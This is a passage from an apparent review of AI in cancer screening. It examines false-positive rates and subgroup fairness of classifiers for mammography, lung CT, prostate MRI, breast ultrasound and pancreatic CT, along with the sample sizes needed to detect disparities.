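| Black women | 104 → 110 | 4.5 → 5.4 | 4.3% → 4.9% | 5 |
| Hispanic women | 108 → 118 | 3.3 → 4.1 | 3.1% → 3.5% | 13 |
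| Non-dense breasts | 79 → 84 | 4.2 → 5.1 | 5.4% → 6.1% | 5 |
| Dense breasts | 137 → 146 | 5.0 → 6.2 | 3.7% → 4.2% | 7 |

Detection rose by a similar proportion, 20% to 23%, in every group, so Louis and colleagues call the benefits equitable. Similar improvements don't make accuracy equal in any of the three senses, however. The PPV for Hispanic women was about half that for White women both before and after AI was introduced. Most of that gap arose because fewer cancers were found among Hispanic women, which the researchers attribute to lower incidence. The rest arose because Hispanic women were recalled more often.

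The last column shows that each additional cancer found came with about three additional false positives among White women, five among Black women and 13 among Hispanic women, which is less reassuring than the word "equitable" suggests. Chance may account for some of this gap, since the effect of AI did not differ by a statistically significant amount between racial groups. Lower cancer rates in some groups would also produce some difference, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

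ASSURE makes it unlikely that this software, used in this way, greatly increased false positives among Black women. Their recall rate rose by 5.6%, close to the 5.7% rise for all women. ASSURE doesn't refute the Duke finding, because the products differ and radiologists in ASSURE could dismiss the software's marks. It was a before-and-after comparison, and seven of its nine authors worked for the manufacturer. Its main outcomes were recalls, detected cancers and PPV, so it doesn't compare the share of cancers missed in each group.

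### Subgroups in the NHS studies

The two British studies published in March 2026 found no notable disparities. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first human reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and neighbourhood deprivation. The system generally flagged a larger share of cancers than the reader did, most clearly in women over 65. In every group, its specificity was either higher than the reader's or no more than five percentage points lower.

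The system failed the noninferiority test for sensitivity in two groups, in both cases because the group contained so few cancers. Among women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, its sensitivity was seven percentage points higher than the reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, who had 21 cancers, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer.

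The researchers also checked calibration, meaning whether women with the same score have the same chance of cancer whatever their group. They found that the system somewhat "overcalled" Asian women and women aged 50 to 59, scoring them too high relative to the others. The effect was clearest at higher thresholds, outside the range that the five services used. The system still had a significantly higher specificity than the first reader in women aged 50 to 54. Both results can hold because the second compares the system with human readers, who flag many women at their first screen, and many women have that screen in their early fifties.

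All the subgroup tests measure whether AI is worse than current practice for a given group, not whether it is equally accurate across groups. If readers already miss more cancers in one group, software that misses just as many in that group will pass.

The five-point margin for specificity is also too wide to rule out a disparity in false positives, because software could flag almost twice as many healthy women in one ethnic group as the reader does and still pass.

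The second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with AI and had 22 readers arbitrate. It found no notable differences between the AI and human arms across 29 subgroups, although 25 of them had fewer than 300 cancers. The largest shortfall by ethnicity was among women with no recorded ethnicity, for whom AI reading was six percentage points less sensitive than human reading. This amounted to about five of 83 cancers, a difference that chance could explain.

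The 45,602 women in this study came from two of the first study's five services and were largely the same women, so this is not independent confirmation. They included 6,264 Asian women, 4,104 Black women and 1,106 women of mixed ethnicity. The first study included about 70,000 more women from three other services, but only 26 more women of mixed ethnicity. Those three services probably recorded ethnicity for few of their patients. The evidence on ethnicity therefore seems to come largely from two London services, where nearly all the machines were made by Hologic.

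### How many cancers a comparison needs

Suppose the software catches 80% of cancers in one group and only 70% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many cancers in each group:

7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 290.

At a rate of eight cancers per 1,000 women, each group would need about 36,000 women to include 290 cancers. A long follow-up reduces the number of women needed, because it adds interval cancers and those found at the next screen. At the Google evaluation's rate of 17 cancers per 1,000, about 17,000 women per group would be enough. If one group is very large, the smaller one needs only about 150 cancers. The mixed-ethnicity group had 21, so an observed sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of plus or minus 17 percentage points.

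The Google evaluation suggests including 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, enough to measure a difference between software and reader to within five points. It estimates that this would require 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group. At the rate in its own data, 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

Small studies often report no difference between groups when they have too few participants to detect one. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by age, race or breast density among 202 American women who went on to have a biopsy. With so few women in each group, the study could have missed even a large disparity, and its researchers call for larger studies.

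Differences in false-positive rates are much easier to detect than differences in sensitivity because nearly every woman screened is healthy. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 6% rate takes about 8,100 healthy women per group. Detecting a gap as large as the one implied between White and Black women at Duke takes only about 600 per group, which is why a study of that size could find it. A programme could therefore check for unequal false-positive rates within months, but might need years to check for unequal sensitivity.

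Researchers can shorten the wait by collecting extra cancer cases from smaller groups, as the arbitration study recommends. These samples can be used to measure sensitivity if the cancers are typical of those in the group. Britain's EDITH trial, which plans to include 660,000 women, may be large enough without them. A group would have to make up about 5.5% of the trial to include 36,000 women.

### Evidence from other countries

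A study in a new country tests a classifier with that country's population, scanners and screening programme at once. Blum and colleagues found large differences between machines within one Swiss programme, so a poor result abroad may have nothing to do with the population. Most available studies also have weaker designs than the British ones.

The best of these studies is from Australia. Waugh and colleagues ran Transpara on 7,533 first screens from a Melbourne service, in an evaluation independent of the manufacturer. Transpara gave 10.6% of the women its top score of 10, while the radiologists recalled 9.7%. It also gave a 10 to 63 of the 67 cancers the radiologists had found, and to all five interval cancers that reviewers judged the radiologists should have seen.

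The software and the radiologists again disagreed about which healthy women looked suspicious. The software gave a score below 10 to 459 of the radiologists' 661 false positives. If the service had recalled only women whom the radiologists wanted to recall and the software scored 10, it would have avoided those 459 false positives but missed four cancers, or one cancer for every 115 false positives avoided. That is much better than the one for every 35 in Münster, but the rule was not tested on new patients in either place.

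In *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography*, Chamveha, Chaiyungyuen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mammograms from women in Thailand. The 58,022 mammograms came from one Bangkok centre, and 72% showed dense breasts. On 9,421 examinations from the same centre that were not used in training, the model had a sensitivity of 93% but a specificity of only 58%, so it flagged 42% of the women counted as healthy. On 761 examinations from other hospitals, sensitivity was again 93% and specificity was 69%.

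The higher specificity at the other hospitals does not show that the model worked better there, because benign findings, which it misclassified most often, were present in 69% of the examinations from the home centre and 26% of those from the other hospitals. Nearly half of the outside examinations showed cancer or a suspicious finding, so the set does not resemble a screening population. In the main test set, radiologists' assessments also served as the reference standard, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the model. The study shows that a locally trained model can keep its sensitivity at other Thai hospitals, but not whether local training helps, because it did not compare the model with an imported product.

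South Korea has tested AI prospectively in a study called AI-STREAM, and Korean researchers have also focused on dense breasts. In one Korean study, five radiologists read mammograms of women with dense breasts, with and without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammo AI falls short to ultrasound in screening dense breasts*, the software raised specificity and reduced the number of women flagged, but adding ultrasound to mammography found more cancers than adding AI did. Only 33 of the women had cancer. So AI may reduce false alarms for women with dense breasts without helping to find tumours that a mammogram cannot show.

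Another Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, illustrates that readers can learn little about who was screened from the country alone. Its participants attended private screening at a single hospital. Most were well educated, many were young, and they were largely company and local government employees or their spouses.

The Israeli evidence is too limited to support a conclusion. Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, compared audit figures from one hospital unit before and after it introduced iCAD software in 2021. The overall detection rate rose from 6.2 per 1,000 in 2019 to 9.3 in 2021, but about half of the mammograms were for diagnosis, not screening. Among women screened at ages 50 to 74, the rate fell from 3.2 to 1.8, based on 14 cancers in 2019 and nine in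 2021. The researchers suspect that registration errors explain a reported false-negative rate of zero.

A Mexican study raises more concern about false positives. In *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution*, the software Breast-SlimView rated 840 of 2,390 women (35%) as high risk, while radiologists rated 257 (11%) as high risk. The gap is partly because the researchers counted the software's "medium" category as high risk. Without follow-up, a comparison with radiologists' ratings also cannot show which of the additional women had cancer. But a clinic that recalled every woman the software rated medium or high would send more than three times as many for tests as one that recalled only those the radiologists rated high risk.

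Models trained on very large data sets still need local tests. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a general-purpose model on 679,911 mammogram images from 21 data sets. Its average AUC was 0.83 on the data sets used to adapt it and 0.76 on outside ones. The two averages cover different mixes of tasks, including some unrelated to finding cancer, so the drop only roughly indicates how much accuracy the model loses in a new setting.

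### Groups missing from the evidence

None of these studies took place in India or an African country. Results for Black women in the United States are a poor substitute for evidence from Africa, where women may be screened at different ages, on different machines and with less access to earlier images. The Mexican study is also a poor guide to Latin America as a whole, and it does not establish how many cancers the software missed in Mexico.

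MASAI, which provides the strongest trial evidence, collected no data on ethnicity, so its finding that false positives did not rise applies only to the Swedish women as a whole. The rate could have risen in a small group without noticeably changing the average. If 5% of the women belonged to a group whose false-positive rate doubled from 14.5 to 29 per 1,000, the overall rate would rise by only 0.7 per 1,000, well within the trial's margin of error.

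## Lung CT, prostate MRI and other cancer imaging

Lung cancer screening produces far more false positives than mammography, so AI has more room to reduce them. The test is low-dose CT, which combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image of the chest, using a fraction of the radiation of a standard CT scan. Programmes offer it mainly to people over 50 who have smoked heavily. Screening cut lung cancer deaths by 20% in the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) and by 24% among men in the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026, *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*).

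Researchers have also tested AI on prostate MRI, breast ultrasound and CT scans of the pancreas, mostly with stored images.

### Nodules, size and growth

A nodule is a small round or oval spot in the lung. Most are harmless, often small lymph nodes or scars from old infections. According to *Lung RADS 2022*, the American College of Radiology's rules for reading lung CT scans, 39% of scans show no nodule or only clearly benign ones. *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules* reports that the chance a nodule is cancer rises from about 1% for those under 6 mm to 64% for those over 20 mm.

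A radiologist often cannot tell a small cancer from a scar on one scan, so programmes use size to decide whom to test further. In the NLST, any nodule of 4 mm or more made a scan positive. This rule flagged 27% of participants at their first scan, and 3.8% of those had cancer, according to *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe*. Among people without cancer, 26.6% had a positive first scan, which is the false-positive rate for that scan. The 96.4% that some articles call the trial's "false-positive rate" is the share of positive results that were wrong, or one minus the PPV.

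Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system, sets higher thresholds. The table gives its rules for solid nodules at a first scan.

| Average diameter | Volume | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | Under 113 mm³ | Annual scan as usual |
| 6 to 8 mm | 113 to 268 mm³ | Scan in 6 months |
| 8 to 15 mm | 268 to 1,767 mm³ | Scan in 3 months, possibly a PET scan |
| 15 mm or more | 1,767 mm³ or more | Diagnostic tests, possibly a biopsy |

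The decision threshold for a solid nodule is 6 mm at a first scan, but 4 mm if the nodule has appeared since the previous scan, because new nodules are more often cancer.

*Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues, 2015) applied the original version of Lung-RADS to the NLST scans. The table scales the results to 10,000 first scans, 110 of them from people with cancer, which is about the same share as in the trial.

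| Per 10,000 first scans | NLST rule | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer flagged | 103 | 93 |
| False positives | 2,631 | 1,266 |
| PPV | 3.8% | 6.9% |

Replacing the 4 mm rule with current rules more than halves the false positives without any software. It also leaves about ten more cancers unflagged, or one for about every 140 false positives avoided, though the next annual scan may reveal some of them. A fair test of AI should therefore compare it with current rules rather than the 4 mm rule.

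Measuring volume makes growth easier to detect. The volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its diameter, so a nodule that grows from 6 to 7.5 mm has almost doubled in volume. If its volume is *V*₁ at one scan and *V*₂ at another *t* days later,

volume-doubling time = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*V*₂ / *V*₁).

A nodule that grows from 113 to 150 mm³ in 90 days has a doubling time of about 220 days. Cancers usually take between 100 and 400 days to double in volume. At 400 days, a 6 mm nodule gains only 0.3 mm in diameter in three months, which is hard to measure reliably by hand. But growth doesn't prove that a nodule is cancer. In one study cited in *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules*, 16% of fast-growing nodules were benign.

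NELSON classified nodules by volume and doubling time, and only 2.6% of its first scans were positive, with a PPV of 36%. But participants with uncertain nodules had a repeat scan and were not counted as positive. Counting repeat scans as further tests can greatly lower the PPV, as the Stockholm study shows. Of 990 women, 55 had a positive first scan, and 152 had an intermediate result that called for another scan in 6 to 12 months. Eight of the 152 later became positive. Grundberg and colleagues report a PPV of 24%, because 15 of the 63 women with positive results had cancer. If the repeat scans are included, 207 women needed further tests and the PPV was 7%. Some of the women were still under observation, so both PPVs could rise.

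Most of these false positives lead to another scan and months of waiting, but a few lead to surgery. In Stockholm, surgeons removed a lobe of one woman's lung and found only scar tissue.

The positive rate also varies between programmes that use the same rules. It ranges from 10.7% to 24.6% in American programmes that use Lung-RADS, according to *Nodule Characteristics, Clinical Risk Factors, and Radiologist Experience*. The same study, of 3,479 first scans in Serbia, found that the radiologist's experience helped predict whether a scan was positive. A low false-positive rate is possible without AI malignancy scores. The British SUMMIT study of 12,773 people had a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a sensitivity of 97%, according to CancerNetwork's *Low-Dose CT Screening for Lung Cancer Shows Large-Scale Efficacy*.

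### Software that finds nodules

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes three separate tasks for AI in lung CT: finding nodules, judging whether a nodule is malignant, and predicting future cancer from the whole scan. Finding more nodules tends to add false positives because the radiologist has more to follow up. Judging malignancy can reduce false positives by clearing harmless nodules that the size rules would flag.

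In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled seven studies and found that radiologists' sensitivity for nodules was 1.39 times as high with detection software as without it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). Four of the five studies that counted false positives per scan found more with the software. The analysis mixed modern AI with older computer-aided detection, and Singh and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. A false positive in these studies is a wrong mark on a scan, which need not lead to a test, because a radiologist can dismiss the mark or decide that the nodule is too small to matter.

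AI can produce many false marks on ordinary hospital scans. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a test of two commercial systems on 102 scans with 5 mm slices, which are thicker than screening programmes normally use. The systems found fewer of the real nodules than radiologists did and produced more false marks, at 5.3 to 8.0 per scan compared with 1.6 to 3.6.

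Jamie Schroeder and colleagues, however, found that AI raised radiologists' sensitivity for lung cancer by 24.3% without meaningfully increasing false positives, Yee reports in *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*. The study targeted cancer rather than nodules in general, which may explain the better result.

The strongest evidence on detection software comes from a randomised trial of people without symptoms who had arranged their own health check-ups. It ran between May and September 2025, and radiologists read each scan either with AI or alone, according to Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports that radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of scans with AI and 32.6% without it. With AI, they also reported more nodules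 large enough to count as positive under Lung-RADS and recommended more follow-up scans, while reading time was about the same.

Doctors had diagnosed no lung cancer in either group by the end of the reported follow-up, so every additional positive result has so far been a false positive. Longer follow-up could still reveal a slow-growing cancer among the people with those results. The ratio of true to false positives might also be better in heavy smokers, who are more likely to have lung cancer.

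A much larger Chinese study, *Early-stage lung cancer detection via thin-section low-dose CT* (Ji, Luo and colleagues, 2025), had results in the same direction. It analysed 259,121 people at one hospital whose age or smoking history put them outside the usual high-risk group. Their average age was 45, and 78.5% had never smoked. About three-quarters had scans with 1 mm slices and AI, and the rest had 5 mm slices without AI.

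| Per 1,000 people | Thin slices with AI | Thick slices without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 353 | 286 |
| Cancers found within a year | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| False positives | 350 | 284 |

The cancer rates are calculated from the published percentages. There were about 45 extra false positives for each additional cancer. The study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of thinner slices, which show small nodules more clearly. It also counted any uncalcified nodule of 4 mm or more as positive, so applying Lung-RADS would have produced far fewer false positives in both groups.

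Ji and colleagues also report better five-year survival among people whose cancers the AI programme found, 95.4% compared with 81.3%. This isn't good evidence that AI saved lives, because finding a cancer earlier lengthens measured survival even if the person dies on the same date. Some of these cancers may also never have caused harm; most were small, early tumours in people who had never smoked.

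### Software that clears whole scans

A screening programme could also use detection software to clear scans without a radiologist when the software finds no nodule above the size threshold.

Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues, in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, tested AI software on 1,252 stored scans from a British screening trial. The software detected all 31 cancers that doctors had diagnosed in the first round, but classed one as negative because its volume was below the 100 mm³ threshold. They estimate that using the software to rule out negative scans could cut the number radiologists read by up to 79%. They conclude that this "does not lead to missed lung cancers", although a programme that relied on it would have cleared the person with the small cancer, as might a human reader applying the same size rule.

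The Stockholm study tested Siemens's AI-Rad Companion on current patients, and both radiologists could see the software's report. The software missed or underestimated 29 of the 207 scans that needed follow-up, but none of the 29 involved a cancer treated before the study's cut-off date. It correctly cleared 489 scans, so Grundberg and colleagues estimate that it could cut workload by 49%. Radiologists had classed 783 scans as negative, so the software would have passed nearly 300 of these on for human reading.

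The radiologists saw the software's report before deciding, so their results and the software's probably look more alike than if they had worked separately. The study also included only 15 cancers, too few to rule out a substantial miss rate.

### Estimating malignancy

In 2019, Google published an influential lung cancer model that Ardila and colleagues had trained on NLST scans to estimate the chance of cancer from the whole chest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Paradigm of Lung Cancer Management* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.94 and outperformed radiologists in some tests where neither had an earlier scan. In those tests, its false-positive rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of six radiologists. When an earlier scan was available, the model and the radiologists performed about equally well.

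Sybil, which Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues published in 2023, estimates a person's chance of being diagnosed with lung cancer within one to six years from a single CT scan, without information about age or smoking. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 NLST scans, according to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*. The one-year AUC was 0.92 on NLST scans kept out of training, 0.86 at Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.94 at a hospital in Taiwan. The one-year estimate depends mostly on cancers already visible on the scan, whereas the six-year estimate is more like a risk model's.

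*Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021) describes a network that a Dutch group trained to score individual nodules, using 16,077 NLST nodules, 1,249 of them malignant. Scoring each nodule addresses false positives most directly, because a radiologist can use the score to decide whether a particular nodule needs another scan.

In *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*, Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues tested the Dutch model on first scans from 4,146 people in Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials. The scans showed 7,614 benign nodules and 180 malignant ones. They compared the model with PanCan, an established formula that combines nodule features with facts about the patient, such as family history.

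| | Dutch model | PanCan |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all nodules, cancers diagnosed within a year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUC, nodules of 5–15 mm, cancers diagnosed within a year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| AUC, cancers and benign nodules of matching size | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Benign cases cleared, nodules of 5–15 mm | 68.1% | 47.4% |

The last row sets each model's threshold so that it missed no cancer diagnosed within a year. Of 1,000 benign cases, PanCan would flag 526 as suspicious and the Dutch model 319, or 39% fewer. The Dutch model's advantage is in nodules of intermediate size, which often lead to repeat scans. Across all nodules, the two models performed equally well for cancers diagnosed within a year, because size alone separates most large cancers from small benign spots. When the researchers matched cancers with benign nodules of similar size, even the Dutch model ranked only 79% of pairs correctly.

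The 39% figure is probably optimistic for a new clinic. A threshold that misses no cancer in one data set has to be set using that data set's own cancers, and it could miss some elsewhere. The 5–15 mm group contained only 129 malignant nodules, including those diagnosed after the first year. Most programmes also don't use PanCan at 100% sensitivity to decide on follow-up, so the study doesn't show how many people the model would spare a scan under Lung-RADS.

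The 2021 study had already tested the model on scans from the Danish trial, so the data were not entirely new either. Antonissen says in RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) that the tools still need prospective validation. Siemens Healthineers was one of the study's two funders.

Other studies of malignancy models often use samples with far more cancer. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, included 9,884 nodules, of which 20% were malignant, compared with 2% in the European screening trials. PPVs from samples with that much cancer do not apply to screening.

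Accuracy can also fall when every patient has a worrying nodule. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* tested Sybil on hospital patients whose nodules had not gone away, and its one-year AUC was only 0.67. Sybil underestimated the risk of low-risk nodules and overestimated that of high-risk ones. Some scans used contrast dye, unlike Sybil's training scans, but excluding the contrast scans raised the AUC only to 0.68. The AUC was more likely low because the study left out people with no suspicious nodule, whose low scores account for much of Sybil's AUC in a screening programme.

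A review described in AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) found 91 new lung models published between January 2020 and January 2026. Of the 35 that classify nodules, only five had been checked externally for whether their predicted risks matched the actual share of cancers. Doctors act on the predicted risk, so if a model reports a 10% risk for nodules that are malignant 2% of the time, more people will have needless biopsies, however well the model ranks the nodules. The reviewers considered none of the 91 models ready for clinical use.

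### From White heavy smokers to everyone else

Google's model, the Dutch model and Sybil were all trained on NLST scans. The trial's participants were 55 to 74 years old and had smoked at least 30 pack-years, equal to a pack a day for 30 years. In the NLST scans used to validate Sybil, 91% of patients were White and 4.5% were Black, according to CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening risk prediction*.

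Researchers have since tested Sybil on several other groups.

| Group | Cancers | One-year AUC | Six-year AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago screening programme, 62% Black | 68 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| US health system, women | – | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| US health system, men | – | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Asian check-up centre, all clients | 92 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| South Korean hospital, never-smokers | 115 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

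The Chicago result comes from 2,092 people at a hospital that serves many poor patients. Accuracy remained strong among Black participants, according to ecancer's *WCLC 2025* (2025). *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* found that Sybil predicted women's six-year risk better than men's, even though its training data came mostly from men.

Another model did less well than Sybil in Chicago. *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations* combined scans with clinical information from the NLST and tested the model on patients from the same Illinois health system. The model was less accurate for Black participants, and retraining it on some of the local data improved it. So Sybil's success doesn't show that other models trained on the NLST will work for Black patients.

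The two Asian studies seem to disagree about people who have never smoked. *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk* (Lee, Chae and colleagues) tested Sybil on 18,057 people at one check-up centre. Among those who had smoked little or not at all, its AUC was 0.89 for cancers visible on the first scan but 0.56 for later cancers, barely better than chance. The other study covered more than 21,000 people in South Korea who had arranged their own scans. ATS's *Deep Learning Can Predict Lung Cancer Risk from Single LDCT Scan* (2025) reported good performance at one and six years, including in never-smokers, for whom Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Predict Future Lung Cancer Risk from a Single CT Scan?* gives a six-year AUC of 0.79.

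Much of the disagreement probably comes from which cancers the studies counted. A six-year AUC normally includes cancers already visible on the first scan, which are easy to rank, but Lee and colleagues separated them out. Sybil can apparently find existing tumours in never-smokers, but the evidence that it can predict new ones is weak. Never-smokers' scans may lack the lung damage that can signal future risk in heavy smokers. Lee and colleagues had only 41 cancers among people with little or no smoking history, so their figure of 0.56 is imprecise.

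All these results are AUCs, so they do not show whether a single threshold would produce more false positives in some groups than in others. Sybil's scores also change with slice thickness and how the scanner's software reconstructs the image, which adds to this uncertainty.

### Prostate MRI

Prostate screening usually starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Men with a high result may have an MRI scan. Radiologists grade how suspicious the scan looks from 1 to 5 on a scale called PI-RADS, and a grade of 3 or more often leads to a biopsy.

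Prostate MRI is meant to find "clinically significant" cancer, which most studies define as Gleason grade group 2 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5 that reflects how abnormal the cells look. Grade group 1 cancer seldom causes harm, so studies count a scan that leads only to this diagnosis as a false positive. Reducing false positives can therefore also reduce overdiagnosis.

The largest comparison of AI with radiologists is PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI), an international competition and study. Its organisers trained the final system on 9,207 examinations from the Netherlands and tested it on 1,000 from the Netherlands and Norway, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*. The AI used scans made without contrast dye. Its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the participating radiologists.

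Saha, Bosma and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2024. On 400 of the test examinations, 62 radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%. At the same sensitivity, the AI produced 50.4% fewer false positives and led to 20% fewer diagnoses of grade group 1 cancer. Of every 100 men without significant cancer, the radiologists would have flagged 42 and the AI 21.

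The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the AI with the radiologists' original reports on all 1,000 examinations. At a sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the radiologists. When writing those reports, the radiologists knew the patients' histories and could consult colleagues. The reduction by half therefore applies to a reading experiment and is unlikely in a hospital with experienced radiologists.

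PI-CAI's patients also differed from a screening population. They had MRI because a doctor already suspected prostate cancer, and about a quarter of all the study's examinations showed significant cancer. They were closer to the men a screening programme would send for MRI after a PSA test, but a programme would include more men with a slightly raised PSA and no other sign of disease. Software that works well on referred patients could have a different false-positive rate in those men.

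Newer evaluations are less favourable to AI. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* evaluated a commercial product on 252 patients at six British sites. The product's AUC was 0.91, below the radiologists' 0.95. At the preset threshold its specificity was 67%, so it flagged a third of the men without significant cancer. As in studies of stored mammograms, the reference standard favoured the radiologists, because men counted as healthy if radiologists had read their scan as negative and they had no biopsy.

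In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, 830 of 959 patients had significant cancer. The AI's specificity was 37.2%, compared with 20.9% for the radiologists, but its sensitivity was 91.3%, compared with their 96.0%. The AI therefore produced 21 fewer false positives but missed 39 more significant cancers. The large gain in specificity spared few men a biopsy because only 129 did not have significant cancer. In a screening population, where most men do not have it, the same changes in specificity and sensitivity would avoid more false positives than they would add missed cancers, though accuracy might also differ there.

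*Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports on one system's routine use, in which the software supported radiologists' reports on 1,978 consecutive examinations. The AUC was 0.92, about the same as in earlier tests, and radiologists' workload fell by 32%. On a public data set, the AUC was only 0.83. The AUC in routine use suggests that the software still ranked examinations well, but it does not show whether fewer healthy men had biopsies.

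### Breast ultrasound

Ultrasound finds some cancers that dense tissue hides on a mammogram, but it also adds false positives. In J-START, a Japanese randomised trial of women in their forties, adding ultrasound to mammography raised sensitivity from 77.0% to 91.1% and lowered specificity from 91.4% to 87.7%. The lower specificity means 370 more false positives per 10,000 women without cancer.

*Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound exams* (Shen, Shamout and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier developed at New York University on 288,767 examinations. Its AUC was 0.976 on a test set of 44,755 examinations. In a separate experiment, ten radiologists assessed stored images. With the AI's help, their false-positive rate fell by 37.3% and they requested 27.8% fewer biopsies, with no loss of sensitivity.

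If the same relative reduction applied in J-START, the false-positive rate with ultrasound would fall from 12.3% to 7.7%, below the 8.6% for mammography alone. That estimate is optimistic, because the New York images came from one health system and included women who had ultrasound because of a lump or an abnormal mammogram. The radiologists were also reading stored images, so their decisions could not affect a patient. The classifier's accuracy also depends on the ultrasound machine and on the person who holds the probe and chooses which images to save.

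### Pancreatic cancer and the problem of rarity

Pancreatic cancer usually causes no symptoms until it has spread, so early detection is attractive. But its rarity makes false positives much harder to control. Suppose 100,000 people have a scan, 20 of them have pancreatic cancer, and a classifier finds 18 of the 20.

| Specificity | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2,999 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
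| 99.9% | 100 | 15% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 64% |

With a specificity of 97%, the pancreatic classifier gives 167 false positives for each cancer found. The same specificity gave five in the earlier mammography example, where breast cancer was 40 times as common as pancreatic cancer is here. To match that example's PPV of 17%, the pancreatic classifier would need a specificity of about 99.91%. Further tests after a positive result can include an endoscopy with a needle biopsy, so thousands of false positives would cause real harm.

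The best-known classifier for detecting pancreatic tumours is PANDA, which reads CT scans made without contrast dye. Radiologists rarely look for these tumours on such scans because they look so much like the surrounding tissue. But hospitals make many of these scans for other reasons, so PANDA could check the pancreas without additional scans.

*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia et al., 2023) describes PANDA, a model trained on 3,208 patients from one Chinese centre. Its AUC for finding pancreatic lesions was between 0.986 and 0.996 across ten centres. In 20,530 consecutive hospital patients, it had a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9%.

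That specificity is close to what the example requires, but it is uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance. Among 20,000 healthy people, a specificity of 99.9% means about 20 false positives, but the true rate could easily be as low as 12 or as high as 31 per 20,000. In the example, the PPV would then be between 10% and 23%.

Second, the figures count any pancreatic lesion as a correct flag, including cysts and benign growths. Flagging a harmless cyst is a success for lesion detection but would be a false positive in a cancer screening programme. Incidental cysts are common in older people, so the PPV for cancer must be lower than the PPV for lesions.

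*The New York Times* reported in January 2026 that a hospital in Ningbo, China, had run PANDA on more than 180,000 scans since November 2024 and had found about two dozen pancreatic cancers. At a specificity of 99.9%, that many scans would produce about 180 false positives, or seven or eight for each cancer. These were hospital patients, some of whom had symptoms, so there would probably be more false positives per cancer among healthy people.

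### How the evidence compares with mammography

The table sets the most informative result on false positives for each use of AI beside the MASAI mammography trial.

| Use of AI | Type of study | Who had the scans | False positives with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography (MASAI) | Randomised trial | Women in routine screening | No change |
| Finding lung nodules | Randomised trial | People at self-arranged check-ups | More follow-up scans, no cancers found |
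| Judging lung nodules (Antonissen and colleagues) | Stored scans | Participants in screening trials | 39% lower than with PanCan for 5–15 mm nodules |
| Prostate MRI (PI-CAI) | Stored scans | Men with suspected cancer | 50% lower than in a reading experiment, no change from routine reports |
| Breast ultrasound | Stored scans | Screening and diagnostic patients | 37% lower in a reading experiment |
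| Pancreatic CT (PANDA) | Stored scans | Hospital patients | About 1 per 1,000, counting only people without any lesion |

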